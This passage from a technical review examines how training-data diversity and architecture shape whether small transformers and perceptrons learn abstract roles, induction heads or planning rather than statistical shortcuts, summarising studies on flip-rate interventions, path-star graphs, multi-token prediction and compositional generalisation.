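Li and Webb separated the two explanations by training small networks from scratch. Each prompt contained a complete example followed by an unfinished one. After "dog cat dog plane car", the answer is "plane", and after "dog cat cat plane car", it is "car". They drew new random tokens for every prompt. Their standard network was a 12-layer transformer with about 90 million parameters.

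In the small networks, three heads in one early layer behaved like Llama's symbol abstraction heads, the first part of its mechanism, but the other two groups of heads did not form. Instead, later layers transformed the vector at the last position differently for each rule, so that the right token could be read out.

To measure whether a network relied on abstract roles, Li and Webb used a causal intervention on the third token, which reveals the rule. They averaged its vector over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. In an ABA prompt, they then changed the vector z at every layer:

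z ← z − mean(ABA) + mean(ABB).

The input tokens stay the same. If the network relies on an abstract role, it should now follow the other rule and answer "car" instead of "plane". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this happens.

| What varied in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | Near 0% with 200, 100% from 100,000 |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100, close to 100% from 500 |
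| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 rules, 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 98% with none, near 0% with all |

The first row is the least surprising, since networks trained on very few prompts memorised them and failed on new ones. The networks with small vocabularies are more interesting because they answered new prompts correctly while their flip rate was still close to zero. They had learned a solution based on token statistics that worked without abstract roles. The comparison between two rules and ten is harder to interpret because the patterns also differed in length, with three tokens in the two-rule case and five in the ten-rule case.

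Li and Webb deliberately created a shortcut by tying tokens to roles. During training, half of the tied tokens appear only as A and half only as B, so a network can learn each token's role without comparing anything. At test time, they reversed the roles. When every token was tied, networks trained with 100 tokens did well on the ordinary test but failed the reversed one, while networks trained with a much larger vocabulary passed the reversed test. Presumably it is easier to learn one comparison than the separate roles of thousands of tokens.

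For vocabulary size, the table shows the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%, but a low rate at that point was not always permanent. When training continued far beyond it, networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens also developed the mechanism, much as in grokking. Varied data thus made the mechanism appear sooner.

The size of the network affected this delay too. With 50 tokens, a two-layer network with half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% as soon as its accuracy converged. The 12-layer network's flip rate was 0% when its accuracy converged and rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. The smaller network took longer to solve the task, but it seems to have skipped the statistical solution. Both networks learned the same task with the same vocabulary, so the choice of network influenced which solution came first.

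### Removing the transformer's features

Next, Li and Webb removed, one at a time, features that might help a transformer learn abstract roles. They trained these networks with 10,000 tokens and five million prompts, and measured the flip rate at the end of training.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate feed-forward weights at each position | 100% |
| One shared matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
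| A small network compares queries and keys, instead of a product | About 90% |
| Plain multilayer perceptron, without attention | 100% |

A multilayer perceptron, which is a stack of fully connected layers, received the whole prompt as one long vector. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. The transformer also had more than five times as many parameters, so the difference in speed doesn't measure the benefit of attention alone.

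A second task required retrieval by key. For example, the correct answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". In a similar intervention, both the transformer and the perceptron had a flip rate of 100%. Restricting each token to one role, either name or attribute, reduced the transformer's rate to 44%.

This is good evidence that a network can learn abstract roles without attention if its data are varied enough. Li and Webb conclude more broadly that such learning depends mainly on data diversity, not architecture. But they tested the altered transformers only on highly varied data. They did give the perceptron less varied data, and it failed in much the same way as the transformer. They did not test whether a stronger bias, such as the Abstractor's, would help a network with only 50 or 100 tokens. They also did not test longer inputs, where reusing the same step matters most. The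 flip rate shows that the perceptron uses information about roles, but how it computes them is still unknown.

### Why varied distances favour lookup

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically how varied data can favour one solution over another. In their task, a trigger token appears twice, and the network must predict the token that followed it the first time. An induction head solves this by finding the earlier trigger and copying the next token. A positional shortcut uses the second trigger's position to calculate where the answer should be.

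In every training sequence, the same number of filler tokens, ℓ, comes before each trigger. The second trigger is then at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at position ℓ + 2. If ℓ = 3, these are positions 9 and 5. If a test sequence instead has one filler token before the first trigger and five before the second, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. The induction head finds the answer, while the shortcut copies the filler token at position 5.

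Both solutions fit all the training data, but training strengthens them at different rates. Only sequences with ℓ = 3 strengthen the link from position 9 to position 5, whereas every sequence strengthens the link from a trigger to the token after its earlier occurrence. If q_ℓ is the share of sequences with ℓ filler tokens, the relative strength of the shortcut is

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where the maximum and the sum run over all values of ℓ in the training data. Dividing by ℓ reflects the weaker signal from longer sequences, in which the untrained network spreads its attention over more tokens.

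If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8), or about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues trained a network on each of these distributions. The link from position 9 to position 5 dominated when ℓ was always 3, and matching the trigger dominated when ℓ varied.

They prove that the network generalises to unequal gaps if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens. The network fails on some sequences if R is above another threshold of the same order. More triggers make the lookup harder to learn because each receives a smaller share of the training signal.

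Longer sequences also reduce R, but they take more computation. The method that takes the least computation to keep R at 1/N is to use values of ℓ from 1 to N, each with a probability proportional to ℓ. For three triggers, the probabilities are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives R = 1/3.

The theorem covers a single attention layer after one large training step on each of its two weight matrices. In this model, each token's vector already contains the identity of the previous token, which an earlier layer would normally have to supply. The data therefore determine which of two solutions the model learns, but the architecture has made both easy to reach. Three-layer transformers with ordinary training showed the same trend, with a less sharp change from one solution to the other.

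An induction head can itself be the shortcut in another task. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two-layer transformers the order of neighbouring items in a ranking of seven, such as B > C and C > D. When training questions covered only neighbouring pairs, the network found the same pair in its input and copied the label, but could not work out that B > D. The same architecture succeeded when training also included pairs that were further apart. It also succeeded without such pairs if the researchers first trained it on linear regression, which encourages a network to place items along a line.

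### Supervision that teaches a shortcut

Shortcuts can also come from which outputs are scored during training and what the model is shown. The path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024, is a simple example. A graph has several arms leading out from one start node. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start node and the last node of one arm (the target), and must write out that arm. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example in which the start is 29, the target is 2 and the answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The only real choice is the first step, to 12, and the way to find it is to trace the arm backwards from 2.

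In standard next-token training, the model sees the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one. Once it sees 12, it only has to look up the connection from 12 to 6. Nearly all of the training signal therefore teaches this lookup, and only the first step teaches the search. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the model memorises the first step for its training graphs. On a new graph it picks an arm at random and follows it correctly, so with five arms it is right about a fifth of the time.

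Frydenlund confirmed that small transformers failed in this way even on graphs with nine nodes, then made the task learnable on small graphs through several changes to training:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the answer
- scoring how the model ranks all the remaining nodes of the arm, not just the next one
- training on branching trees and testing on plain arms
- naming a random node of the arm as the target, instead of always the last one
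- mixing arms of different lengths.

The last two changes leave the shortcut available, so blocking it is not essential. Frydenlund argues that all five help because they provide easier versions of the same search. For example, a target two steps away requires a shorter trace than one four steps away.

None of these methods scaled well to graphs with more or longer arms. Architecture also contributes to the difficulty, because a transformer that reads from left to right can pass information only to later positions, which makes a randomly ordered list of connections harder to trace. Standard training succeeded on small graphs when each arm's connections appeared in order, even though they were mixed with those of other arms.

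A related change is to predict several future tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, with extra output layers used only in training. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while those trained to predict two tokens reached 100% with 500,000 examples.

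This method also helps when the shortcut is unavailable. Huang and colleagues used trees that branch at every step, so there is never only one connection to follow. Standard training improved with more data on these trees, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings. They proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction gives the first layer a separate training signal. That layer learns to attend to the target, and the second layer traces the connection backwards. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens.

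*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three earlier methods based on predicting more tokens did not succeed on all the graphs tested, while a method that predicts internal vectors succeeded on all of them.

### New combinations that compute old functions

Training data can also make a model appear to combine steps when it doesn't. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of string operations and tested them on new sequences. Two sequences are "composition equivalent" if they always give the same output. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as picking the letter first and then sorting it. A model that has learned one of these sequences as a single function will pass a test on the other without combining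 any steps.

Models trained only on final answers often did well on such operations. The researchers then replaced the operations with random one-to-one tables of letters, so that different sequences computed different functions. The same kind of model scored zero on new sequences of two to six steps, while models also trained to write out the intermediate results stayed nearly perfect.

In the string-operation experiments, Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. For models trained on final answers, accuracy rose from almost zero when no test sequence had an equivalent to 70–80% when every one did. However, two sequences counted as equivalent here if they agreed on just 1% of inputs. When the definition required 95% agreement, models scored 84% on test sequences without an equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to weaker overlaps that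 the stricter definition misses. The models therefore seem to benefit from partial similarity to familiar functions as well as from exact duplicates.

The study's second factor is module coverage, or how closely the training data matches the test data in where each operation appears and which operations are adjacent. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, even for models that wrote out their steps. Johnston and colleagues found a similar weakness in two-step questions, where models failed if a fact had never appeared in the position the question required.

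Training on equivalent functions seems to help larger models too. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of short programs, its accuracy rose much more if the training set included other implementations of the test functions. They could not control the other differences between real programs, so this result is less certain than the synthetic ones.

### What architecture adds on the same data

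Good coverage can require a lot of data. If a model must be trained on each fact in every position of a chain, a new fact has to appear in ten positions before the model can use it anywhere in a ten-step chain. A model that reuses one copy of its facts could learn the new fact once. Kohli and colleagues' looped transformers came close to this on two-step questions, while ordinary transformers trained on the same data failed.

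The Neural Data Router also learned chains of random one-to-one tables from final answers alone, the kind of task on which Pruthi and colleagues found that models scored zero. Its training data included single functions, which may have helped, since those models saw only complete sequences of several steps. But ordinary transformers trained on the same data as the Neural Data Router failed, so the data alone can't explain its success.

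A built-in bias may still help when data are scarce, even if diverse data make it unnecessary. The Abstractor learned to sort from fewer examples than an equally large control model with ordinary attention. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that relational designs help networks learn abstract rules from less data, although their own results show that a standard transformer can learn such rules.

Better data may also help one architecture more than another. Training on chains that crossed between tasks was enough for ALBERT to learn to combine the tasks well, but not for BERT.

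### Whether a design tuned to one task suits others

A bias that reduces the data needed for one task could lower accuracy on another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* by replacing two nonlinear parts of a transformer, the softmax in attention and the activation function in the feed-forward layers, with adjustable curves. They fitted the curves to one task, then trained new networks from scratch with the curves frozen, sometimes on a different task.

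The tuned designs greatly improved learning on small algorithmic tasks. On addition and nested arithmetic, for example, they learned two to three times faster than the standard transformer. On some tasks they also removed large differences between runs with different random starting weights.

These benefits were mostly limited to the original task and close variants, such as addition with the digits reversed. On other tasks, many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer. Yildirim's unit-length vectors similarly sped up modular addition but failed on rearrangements.

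One experiment also shows that an architecture can absorb information from training examples. To improve copying of long sequences, Teney and colleagues trained the weights on sequences of up to 10 tokens but fitted the curves on sequences of up to 15. New networks with these curves, trained only on the shorter sequences, copied sequences of 16 to 20 tokens more accurately, though still not perfectly.

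On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were much smaller but carried over better between data sets. In networks trained on children's stories, the tuned design raised the share of tokens predicted correctly by at most 0.6 percentage points in most cases and by 2.4 points in the widest network. Nearly all of the benefit came from the feed-forward layers, and replacing softmax did not help. The standard form of attention may therefore already be close to the best of its kind for language.

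The experiments were small, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the differences might disappear with more data. They still consider small-scale effects meaningful because they see learning from less data as the purpose of better architectures. They changed only the nonlinear functions, so the results don't show whether loops, gates or relational heads are equally specialised. They also tuned each design to a single task. They suggest tuning one design to several tasks at once as a next step, which would show whether the drop in performance on other tasks is avoidable.
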